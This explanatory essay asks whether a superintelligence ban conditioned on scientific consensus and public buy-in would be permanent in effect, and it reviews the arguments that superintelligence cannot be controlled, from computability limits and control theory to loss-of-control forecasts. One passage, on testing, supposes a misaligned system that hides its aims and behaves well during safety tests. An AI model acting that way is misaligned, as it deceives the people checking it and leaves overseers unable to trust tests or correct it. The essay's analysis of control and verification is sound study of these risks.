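# Superintelligence bans with a consensus condition: are they permanent, and should advocates say so?

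## The proposed ban and the charge that it is permanent

A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that would forbid building AI far more capable than humans. No country has passed one. The best-known proposal is a single sentence that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, opened for signature on 22 October 2025. Its supporters want a ban that lasts until the public wants superintelligence and scientists agree that it is safe to build. Critics reply that these conditions may never be met, in which case the ban would be permanent even though the proposal doesn't call it that.

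### The Statement and its signatories

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions hold. There must be "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and there must also be "strong public buy-in". The only other text is a short paragraph of context.

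The context paragraph supplies the definition. Superintelligence is AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release for the launch, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), had a lower bar, with "most" in place of "essentially all". A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but planned badly over long periods might clear the lower bar and miss the higher one, so a law with the looser definition would bite sooner. (The release now carries a date of 27 March 2026, but it is the launch text. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates from the day of the launch itself.)

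The unusual mix of first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Mike Mullen, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; five Nobel laureates; several religious leaders; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. One signatory, writing for RUSI, a British defense think tank, puts the number of prominent signers at over 800. The general public followed quickly. The count was 32,214 when the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected early reactions in *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported more than 50,000. The Statement's counter has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group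 Ekō.

The same institute had published an open letter in March 2023 that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading language model. The 2025 Statement sets conditions for ending the ban instead of a minimum length. Mowshowitz stresses that it is also narrower, since the signatories object to building superintelligence and ordinary AI products could continue.

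The Statement is unenforceable as it stands because it names no one to decide when scientists agree and sets no threshold for "broad" or "strong". Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the institute, has said that this was deliberate. In November 2025 he defended the Statement against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, in a debate that the podcaster Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. In Tegmark's view, the public first agrees that it wants some kind of ban, and experts then work out the details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such details in a draft treaty. It presents the treaty as a practical form of the Statement's prohibition that would postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades".

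### Conditional, permanent and de facto permanent bans

A lifting condition is what must happen before a ban ends under its own terms. The Statement has two, called here the consensus condition and the public buy-in condition. A conditional ban has a stated lifting condition but no end date. A permanent ban has neither, so only a new decision by the lawmaker can end it. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September 2026 is openly a permanent ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

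A de facto permanent ban is a conditional ban whose lifting condition will never be met. Suppose a seaside town closes its beach after a sewage leak until the water passes two bacteria tests in a row. Nobody can name the date, but the beach reopens after engineers mend the pipe and the tide clears the bay. If the town instead closed the beach until somebody powered the lifeguard station with a perpetual motion machine, the ban would be de facto permanent, because no such machine can exist. Both bans have the same form, so a visitor would need to know some physics to tell which one is permanent.

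Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who holds that superintelligence is uncontrollable, compares permanent control over such a system to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks his case into numbered premises, includes his claim that guaranteeing safety would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. If he is right about control, the Statement may resemble the second notice. A ban can also become permanent in practice when its condition is possible to meet in principle but people never get round to meeting it.

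International bans rarely have a lifting condition. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None of them names criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mostly cover a single state that wants to leave before the treaty's purpose is fulfilled. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, even a treaty with no exit clause can end if all its parties consent. "Permanent" therefore describes a treaty's terms, not how long it will actually last.

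In the Statement, "not lifted before" sets a minimum, so a government could keep the ban after both conditions were met and still follow the wording. The consensus condition concerns what scientists agree on, not whether control is possible, and scientists have agreed on false things before.

It is also unclear what the experts would have to agree on. Finke considers a council of experts whose approval would relax an AI treaty, and finds that the hard part is choosing what to ask it. Governments might ask the council how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the treaty. Or they might give it a fixed list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and relax the treaty once researchers had solved them. The council could easily approve relaxing the treaty under one test but not the other. Finke also expects companies to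 try to satisfy the letter of the condition regardless of its purpose, and opponents of AI to try to keep the treaty in force after the danger has passed.

### The charge

*Debating Superintelligence* (DebateUS, March 2026), a beginner's guide for student debaters whose set topic was the Statement, makes the most explicit version of the charge. It argues that the consensus condition is circular, because the evidence scientists need may be available only to someone who has built a superintelligence, which the ban forbids. The guide draws a contrast with bridge engineers, who can test materials and model stresses before anyone drives across, whereas nobody can test a superintelligence that does not exist. It adds that even if one existed, people might be unable to verify their control over it, since it would exceed human abilities.

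The guide also argues that no demonstration of safety would win over the whole public, because people judge superintelligence partly by their values and their sense of what it is to be human. Opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops has lasted for decades despite scientific agreement that they are safe. On this argument, neither condition can be met, so the ban could end only if somebody persuaded the country to set both aside. That debate would be about whether superintelligence is desirable at all. DebateUS concludes that the Statement "functionally encodes a permanent ban".

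This is a short argument from an introductory guide, and its point about public opposition is weaker than its point about circularity. Many people still dislike nuclear power and modified crops, yet reactors run and farmers plant the crops in many countries, so lasting opposition from a minority does not show that strong support can never form. The circularity argument is harder to answer, but it assumes that only a finished superintelligence could provide enough evidence. Researchers might develop a method of control on weaker systems, which the ban would still allow. Finke describes one candidate, in which they would extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned and then prove mathematically that it meets a stated safety requirement. People like Yampolskiy dispute that success on weaker systems would carry over to a superintelligence. The charge that the ban is permanent therefore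 relies on the arguments that superintelligence cannot be controlled. Without them, DebateUS has shown little more than that consensus would be difficult and slow to reach.

Ball is a more serious critic, and he shares the central premise. In the debate with Tegmark, he said that speculation cannot settle whether superintelligence is safe and that "you have to actually build the thing to some extent" in a constrained setting and study it there. He also objected that regulators do not ask anyone to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration asks manufacturers for positive statements about parts and procedures, such as the composition of a turbine, rather than proof that an aircraft will never crash.

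Tegmark answered that he wants no more than other industries already accept. Before building a nuclear reactor, a company must calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, and a drug company must show independent experts the results of its trials. This is a fair reply to the complaint about proving a negative, because scientists could agree that a risk is acceptably small without agreeing that it is zero. It answers the circularity problem less well. Drug trials involve giving people the drug, and the equivalent for superintelligence would be to build one under supervision, which a ban on development rules out.

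Ball starts from the same premise but expects superintelligence research to continue out of public view, whereas DebateUS expects it to stop. He thinks a government with such a ban would have to let some approved group do the research, and that this group would become a monopoly, perhaps a global cartel run by governments. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball wrote that he would have kept silent if the Statement had just said "we shouldn't do this ever", and that the "until proven safe" part was what worried him. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, was surprised because he had thought that clause was a concession to people like Ball.

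Whether "until" means ten years or forever matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to gain from superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates how much in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper that counts only the interests of people now alive. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that went well would cure aging and raise this to about 1,400. If launching it today has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch lengthens the average life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or *x* is below about 97%. If he assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay is typically less than ten years. On these figures, a permanent ban would itself be a catastrophe for people now alive, because they would lose the chance of more than a thousand extra years of life.

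But if the starting risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress, the best policy in the model is never to launch. Someone who believes that control is impossible, and that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, accepts those conditions. For such a person, permanence is no reason to oppose the ban, though it may still be a reason to object to how advocates describe it.

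### Three questions in one charge

DebateUS contrasts the Statement's cautious appearance with its alleged effect. The Statement's effect, the intention behind it and the honesty of its wording need separate answers, but this contrast can easily lead readers to treat them as one issue.

If superintelligence cannot be controlled, whether the ban is permanent depends on what scientists, voters and legislators would go on to do, not on the motives of the people who proposed it.

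A ban can be permanent in effect without its advocates expecting it to be. They may sincerely believe that researchers will meet its condition in twenty years when that condition is in fact out of reach. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built by anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to favor building superintelligence after some very long delay.

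An advocate who privately doesn't expect the condition to be met can still repeat the Statement without saying anything false. Whether advocates should add that the ban may be permanent therefore depends on what listeners take "until" to mean. Signatories have not all described the proposal the same way. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

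A fair judge of the charge would first establish what people who think superintelligence is uncontrollable actually claim, because "nobody can guarantee control" is a weaker claim than "nobody can achieve it". She would then ask whether the ban would be permanent even if they are right, since scientists can reach a mistaken consensus and legislators can repeal a law whose condition has not been met. Next she would estimate how long the ban would last, allowing for her own uncertainty about the arguments, and check her estimate against how conditional bans in other fields have ended. She would also read what advocates have said about their expectations before accusing any of them of hiding something. After that, she could decide whether the conditional wording is honest, and then whether advocates would do better to call the ban permanent.

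## What the uncontrollability arguments claim

An uncontrollability argument is an argument that humans cannot keep a superintelligence under control, either in principle or by any feasible method. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey that Yampolskiy co-wrote, defines one system as controlling another if it can influence the other so as to bring about the states it wants. People who call superintelligence uncontrollable deny different things about this ability.

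The boldest claim is that no controllable superintelligence could ever exist, whoever built it. A more modest claim is that one might exist, but nobody could confirm that it was controllable before switching it on. Other writers claim that people will not achieve control with the methods, time and incentives they have.

Uncontrollability arguments can make three different claims. The first is that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. The second is that a superintelligence might be controllable, but nobody could verify that it was. The third is that it may be possible to build a superintelligence and prove it controllable, but only with much more time and better tools. Only the third claim gives a reason to expect that a ban's consensus condition could eventually be met.

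An argument can rule out a proof of safety without ruling out a low estimate of risk. A proof would show that a particular design meets a written requirement in every situation the requirement covers. A low risk estimate, which is what Tegmark wants for superintelligence, is less demanding. It requires experts to weigh tests, theory and experience, and conclude that the chance of disaster is acceptably small.

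### The halting problem and the test for harm

The best-known mathematical argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagine a guard program that reads an AI's code and the state of the world, blocks the AI if running it would harm people, and otherwise lets it run. They prove that no guard can do this correctly for every program.

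The proof starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in the 1930s to be unsolvable. Some programs finish, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number with no instruction to stop. The problem is to find a single procedure that can always work out, in finite time, whether any given program will finish on any given input.

Suppose a programmer had such a procedure, called Halt. She could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would finish when run on its own code. G then loops forever if Halt returns "finishes" and stops if Halt returns "runs forever". If she runs G on its own code, G does the opposite of what Halt returns, so Halt is wrong about G and cannot be the procedure she supposed.

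Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm as follows.

1. Suppose there is a test, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and returns TRUE exactly when program R, running on input D, harms humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then carries out an instruction that harms humans. HaltHarm reaches the harmful instruction only if T finishes.
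3. Apply the test to the new program. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is TRUE if and only if T finishes on I.

The test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible, so no such test exists. To apply this result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and that at least one of its possible actions harms humans. They conclude that containment is "incomputable", meaning no single algorithm solves every case.

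This is a claim about verification. Popular accounts often presented it as a claim about control itself. So did the headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, although the text of the release describes the narrower result correctly.

### Why one program can be provably safe when not all are

The main reply came within weeks from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers have to judge only the particular program in front of them, not arbitrary programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

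Three short programs show the difference. The first, CSER's example, prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, so anyone who reads it can prove that it will never do harm. Pérez-Acle (2026) gives a harder case in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. His program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden act if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture says there is no such number, but it was still unproven when he wrote in November 2026, so nobody could yet prove the program safe.

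If we change one line of the second program so that the search stops at 100, a reader can check by hand that each of the 49 even numbers from 4 to 100 is the sum of two primes, from 4 = 2 + 2 to 100 = 3 + 97. This proves that the altered program is safe. No test for harm works on all programs, but two of these three have simple proofs of safety, and a developer who had to demonstrate safety could choose to build something like those two.

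Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change cannot be so restricted, because its programmers will need a language that can express any computation and its input will be the state of the world.

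But using a general-purpose language does not make every program's behavior unprovable. A programmer can write the search that stops at 100 in the same language as the search that may never stop. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation in principle, but nobody concludes that people are therefore unpredictable in principle. CSER acknowledges that a real system may still be too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

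The theorem also applies only to a guard that never errs in either direction. A guard that refused whenever it could not decide would block some harmless actions, but it might never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that in the best case people would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", which Tegmark's standard for nuclear reactors allows. People trust ordinary software even though it also comes without absolute guarantees. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this trust would extend to superintelligence, but they grant that computability theory cannot settle the question.

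### Newer limits on verification

Recent mathematical work has mostly extended the claim about verification. Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that must decide, from the code alone, whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. He considers three rules: a program must never perform a forbidden act, its published output must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every request. For each, he asks whether two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, could both be complete if every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

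He proves that they could not. Running a program for long enough will reveal any forbidden act it commits, but no amount of watching can show that it will never commit one. For secrecy and for answering requests, some compliant programs and some violating ones cannot be identified from any finite amount of evidence. A longer rulebook does not solve this, because any correct rulebook of *n* bits omits some compliant program of about *n* bits. A time limit makes every question answerable, but a checker that never errs must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs.

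Pérez-Acle thinks gatekeeping could still work. A gatekeeper can use a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, with some freedom about the programs in between. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that the difficulty rarely arises by chance and comes mainly from programs designed to contradict the gatekeeper. But random programs are a poor model of a superintelligence with aims of its own, and he does not estimate the probability of harm.

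Verification is harder still if the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, treats self-improvement as a series of steps that each turn one program into another. He proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a program that is safe now will still be safe after its next step. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe. That theorem, from 1953, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every nontrivial property of what programs do. He argues that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would also be a general AI and would need auditing in turn.

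Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people could verify one fixed system at one moment, but denies that they could issue a lasting certificate for a system that can change into something else. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, had proposed a way around such results. They agree that no test can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that designers can build an AI from a finite set of operations they have already proved to be aligned, and require every run to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this makes each finite system checkable but doesn't cover all the systems that self-modification might produce.

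His theorem has the same limitation as the argument from the halting problem, since it concerns a method that would work for every self-modifying system. A designer might still build a particular system that accepts a change to itself only when the change comes with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita classes such schemes as compromises that give up generality, speed of checking or exactness. Whether that matters depends on how freely a superintelligence needs to modify itself. He treats open-ended self-modification as part of general intelligence, whereas the Statement defines superintelligence by its performance on cognitive tasks. A system that refused unproved changes would meet the Statement's definition if it performed well enough, and his mathematics does not show that this is impossible.

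Other results concern how hard it is to verify alignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports Agarwal's finding that checking an alignment property over all possible inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks, a simple kind in which signals pass in one direction. NP-hard means that no known method does it quickly in the worst case. For architectures that can run any program, the problem is undecidable. The paper adds that some restricted systems may still be easy to verify.

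*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) models alignment as an exchange in which humans and AI systems update on each other's messages until they roughly agree. It derives a minimum amount of communication this requires, which implies that nobody can guarantee efficient alignment across all tasks. The paper recommends choosing the tasks wisely. This is easier with a specialized system than with a superintelligence, which by definition covers almost every cognitive task.

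### Yampolskiy's case against full control

Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader claim in a series of papers and in his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he begins by observing that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has done so for the control of superintelligence. He considers a program that plays tic-tac-toe fully controllable. His claim is about the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

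*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, the car pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, the car works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
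- Under delegated control, the car waits for no order. It stops at the gym, because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

He argues that none of the four can provide both safety and control with 100% certainty. His argument against explicit control is a paradox about an AI that is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order, so it is not under control in either case.

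He argues against delegated control by considering Yudkowsky's old proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He argues that such an AI would serve an idealized humanity whose values people today might reject, so people today would be neither in charge nor safe. He describes implicit and aligned control as compromises that trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither.

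The paradox proves little, because an order that nobody could carry out consistently does not describe a state the speaker wants. An AI's failure to follow it is therefore not a loss of control, as *Impossibility Results in AI* defines control. A passenger who wants the car to stop when she tells it to has no reason to worry that it can't obey the order "Disobey!" His criticism of delegated control is better, since an AI that decides everything on people's behalf is not under their control, even if it treats them well.

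The argument is weakest against the compromises. A commenter on *limits to the controllability of agi*, a LessWrong forum post that argues in this style, objected that it covers two extreme cases and gives no reason to rule out everything between them. Researchers who study loss of control are interested in that middle ground. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets aside explicit and delegated control because of the problems Yampolskiy describes, and counts only failures of the two kinds in between as loss of control.

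Yampolskiy concedes that a system that traded some capability for some control could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. He rejects this as a solution because, where human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". That is a judgment about how much risk to accept, and Tegmark's standard is less strict. Another drawback of the compromise is that a system that gave up much of its capability might no longer be a superintelligence.

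Yampolskiy has a further argument that does not depend on a demand for certainty. The control theorists Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Ashby also showed that a regulator needs a wide enough range of responses to deal with the disturbances it meets. Yampolskiy reasons that people cannot model a superintelligence, so they cannot regulate one. If he is right, the risk would be high as well as impossible to rule out. But the theorem about models concerns the best possible regulator, and people may not need the best one. To keep a system within a few broad limits, they might need to model only the behavior that bears on those limits. Whether that would work for a system much more intelligent than they are is an open question.

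Yampolskiy also poses a dilemma about malicious users. If an AI obeys their orders, it is unsafe, and if it refuses them, everyone else loses some control over it too. This is an objection to the idea that any user might have complete control, but it is a weaker objection to a system that refuses a short list of orders and follows the rest.

Yampolskiy quotes his opponents at length, including Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who thinks that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible, unless they produce a proof. Yudkowsky makes the related objection that calling safe superintelligence impossible in theory is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. When he calls something impossible himself, he means "I can't see any way to do that", not that there is a mathematical proof. He once said that, with 200 years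 to work on the problem and no penalty for failure, he would feel relaxed about humanity's chances. His pessimism is therefore about whether the problem can be solved in practice, whereas Yampolskiy tries to prove that full control and full safety cannot exist together.

### Aguirre's *Control Inversion*

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, makes a case that depends less on perfection. His *Control Inversion* (2025) defines meaningful human control as people's ability to comprehend the system, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He distinguishes this from alignment, which he considers a vaguer notion that people often confuse with control. He then gives three arguments that control in this sense is essentially unattainable for superintelligence.

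The first is that control is adversarial, because people would be in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and whatever restrictions they began with would fail. An obvious reply is that designers choose the system's goals and could try to choose ones that lead it to cooperate, as the AI researchers Everitt and Hutter suggest in a passage Yampolskiy quotes.

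*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains why this is difficult. A superintelligence that accepted correction would be accepting constraints it could overcome, and saying it would do so because it valued them only restates the alignment problem. The paper also raises the possibility that a capable enough system might accept correction for reasons of its own, such as keeping people's trust. Nobody knows how to bring about either outcome reliably, but both are at least conceivable. The argument from conflict therefore better supports the claim that building a controllable superintelligence is infeasible than the claim that none could exist.

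Aguirre's second argument is meant to hold even if alignment were perfect. He compares humanity to a chief executive who lives at 1/50th of the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the office, and a year of the company's business takes up about a week of her life. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, explains in *Import AI 435* (2025) that the staff mean well but cannot wait weeks for each answer, so they find ways to work around her until the company in effect runs itself. Clark calls the analogy "quite persuasive".

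The analogy is persuasive about detailed supervision but weaker about the power to stop a system. A board of directors that meets four times a year runs far more slowly than its company, yet it can dismiss the chief executive because banks and courts will enforce its decision. People would need something equally dependable to enforce an order to shut down a superintelligence, and the analogy does not show that they could never have it. The Statement requires both safety and control, but under this argument a perfectly aligned system might be safe without being controllable. Scientists who accepted the argument could agree that such a system would do no harm and still deny that its makers had met the consensus condition.

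The third argument is about the conditions under which companies and governments develop AI. Competition pushes them to move fast, economic pressure leads people to delegate more and more decisions, and systems may spread without anyone's permission. Aguirre adds that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would be quicker than most people assume, so developers are much closer to building superintelligence than to controlling it. These are reasons to expect failure in a race. An effective ban would stop the race, and they would then be much weaker evidence about what careful researchers could achieve.

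Some of the wording in Aguirre's *Control Inversion* suggests that no superintelligence could be controllable, especially where he says the gap in speed and depth of thought makes control "either impossible or meaningless". His conclusion is more limited, and the paper is best understood as an argument about feasibility. He writes of what will happen "on our current path", and allows that a technical route to controlled superintelligence might exist in theory, through formally verified systems that developers build with extreme care and make more capable gradually. That would take an almost complete reversal of present priorities. Aguirre (2025) made a similar concession earlier that year in *Keep the Future Human*, suggesting that architectures unlike today's might allow guaranteed control through verified properties. Clark also reads *Control Inversion* as a forecast of what happens if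 the current technology continues along its default commercial path.

Researchers are also considering approaches other than formal verification, such as having weaker systems oversee stronger ones, perhaps by giving the overseer extra computing power or having two strong systems debate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as an open research problem and warns that such methods might not scale to superhuman systems.

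Another route is to build systems that do not act as agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his co-authors argue that the main dangers of losing control require three properties together, including a drive to pursue goals, and that removing any one of them would avert most of the risk. Aguirre's case is about agents, so much of it would not apply to a superintelligence that only answered questions. Such a system might still come to act as an agent, since the same paper notes that a user can make a language model without goals behave as though it had them by writing goals into its input.

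### What each argument would rule out

The last two columns assume that each argument is sound. "Proof" means a proof that a particular superintelligence is safe and controllable, and "low risk" means an expert estimate that the chance of losing control is acceptably small.

| Argument | What it denies | Does it block a proof? | Does it block a low risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues, from the halting problem | Verification: an exact test for harm that works on every program | No, if designers choose a system they can analyze | No |
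| Pérez-Acle, on rulebooks | Verification: a complete and checkable list of safe programs | No, since many particular programs have proofs | No |
| Gumbau Mezquita, on self-modification | Verification: a lasting certificate for a system free to rewrite itself | Not for a fixed system; he thinks so for one that rewrites itself freely | No |
| Agarwal's result, in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* | Verification: a general check over all inputs that is also quick | Not for some restricted systems | No |
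| *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* | Feasibility: efficient alignment on all tasks | No | No, but it may make one costly to reach |
| Yampolskiy, on the four kinds of control | Existence: complete safety together with complete control | Yes | No, unless any risk at all is too much |
| Yampolskiy, from control theory | Existence: humans able to regulate a superintelligence | Yes | Yes |
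| Aguirre, on conflict | Feasibility: winning a contest with a more capable opponent | Not if the formally verified route works | Yes, on the current path |
| Aguirre, on speed | Feasibility: human oversight that keeps pace, even with an aligned system | Yes for all five properties together; perhaps not for shutdown alone | Yes for loss of control; not for harm |
| Aguirre, on competition | Feasibility: careful development during a race | No | Yes, while the race lasts |

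## Whether an unmeetable condition makes the ban permanent

Even if people can never control a superintelligence, a ban with a consensus condition might still end, because scientists, officials and legislators decide when it ends, and they may be wrong or impatient. To conclude that the ban is permanent, a critic needs three more premises, numbered 2 to 4 here.

1. Humans cannot control a superintelligence.
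2. Scientists will not agree on something false, so they will never agree that superintelligence will be built safely and controllably.
3. Officials will read the condition strictly, so nothing short of a demonstration of control will satisfy them.
4. No legislature will repeal or amend the ban while its condition is unmet.
5. Therefore the ban never ends.

The conclusion follows, but only if three forecasts about human behavior hold for as long as the ban lasts.

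### Scientists can agree on something false

If scientists wrongly agreed that superintelligence could be controlled, their consensus would still meet the Statement's condition. Hardin's press release for the launch instead describes a prohibition until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable", a condition that a mistaken consensus would not meet. But somebody would have to judge whether the technology was reliably safe, and would presumably ask scientists, so the same mistake could still end the ban.

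*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the case for halting frontier AI by treaty into separate claims. One is that a misaligned system conceals its aims until people have already lost control. If that is true, the mistake could arise because the evidence scientists gather beforehand will look reassuring whether or not the system is controllable.

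A testing model in Bostrom's working paper gives an idea of how fast confidence could grow. He supposes that scientists start out ignorant of how dangerous a finished system is, and give equal weight to seven possible risks of catastrophe: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. The average is 50%. A system with risk *r* fails each safety test with probability *r*. If the system stays the same between tests, one pass should lower the scientists' average estimate to about 20%, because a very dangerous system would probably have failed. A second pass lowers it to about 12% and a third to about 9%. (This leaves out the safety work that reduces the risk between tests in his full model.)

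That reasoning is good as long as dangerous systems tend to fail the tests. A system that recognized the tests and behaved well during them would pass all three however dangerous it was, and the scientists would settle on 9% for a system that might be certain to escape them. Bostrom assumes that even without deception, the tests can pick out a "clearly terrible" system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

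In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark used thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects, to show how a developer can miss a danger. He said its makers would not have released it if they had known, but the matter was complicated and they didn't realize. Tegmark placed the disaster in the United States, but most of the victims were born elsewhere, because a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept refusing to approve the drug without better safety data. A requirement for "broad" consensus would not let a single skeptic block approval this way.

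A sound argument that superintelligence is uncontrollable would make a mistaken consensus less likely, since scientists could read it and be persuaded, just as physicists do not keep reopening the question of perpetual motion. But a mathematical proof persuades more reliably than a forecast, and arguments that the risk cannot be made even low, such as Aguirre's, are closer to forecasts. A single mistaken consensus could also end the ban, and if the ban lasts for 200 years and each generation of scientists judges the matter afresh, there will be many opportunities for one to form.

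People who are certain that superintelligence is uncontrollable therefore have reason to think the Statement is too weak, since it would let the ban end when it should not. That objection is nearly the opposite of the complaint that the ban is permanent.

### Proof or acceptably low risk

The strict reading of the consensus condition requires scientists to agree that somebody has proved a particular superintelligence will stay under control. The risk-based reading requires them to agree that the chance of losing control is small enough to accept. The Statement's wording fits either reading, since it doesn't mention proof, and people say a bridge will hold without meaning that it could not possibly fall.

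Tegmark defended the risk-based reading in his debate with Ball, which Shapira published in full. The two systems he used as models, drug approval and reactor licensing, both accept some risk. Experts who approve a drug weigh its side effects against its benefits. He proposed an "FDA for AI" that would not need to define superintelligence. A company would have to show that certain outcomes, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government, were acceptably unlikely.

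Ball replied that aviation regulators ask for positive statements about parts and procedures rather than proof of a negative. Tegmark answered that the government ultimately wants a high-level figure, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure, and that companies can choose how to achieve it. Ball then asked what the positive statements would be for a system that is "extremely general" by nature.

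A risk-based standard already answers Ball's point about negatives, but his question about generality is harder. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft will fail because they have records of earlier aircraft and have tested the parts until they broke. No such records exist for superintelligence, so an estimate would have to come from theory and from weaker systems. Tegmark and three MIT graduate students tried to make one by calculating how often control would fail under recursive scalable oversight, a popular proposal in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in a chain. In their most optimistic scenario, he said, control failed 92% of the time.

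Other estimates are much lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people, with no new regulation, at about 0.01%. If officials set the limit at 1%, Ball's estimate would already be below it, while Tegmark's would be far above it. A risk-based reading makes the condition easier to meet, but scientists who disagreed this widely would not have a consensus under either reading.

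The choice of reading matters less if control is impossible, because an accurate estimate of the risk would be very high. Under the risk-based reading, the ban would then end only if scientists underestimated the risk, though that reading might make the mistake easier. The choice matters much more to someone who thinks that a controllable superintelligence could exist but that nobody could ever prove it controllable. In that case, the ban would never end by its own terms under the strict reading, while under the risk-based reading scientists might one day agree, perhaps correctly, to end it.

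Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, does not believe anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks people should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other things, because not building it has serious downsides too. So at least two prominent supporters reject the strict reading, and the text does not require it.

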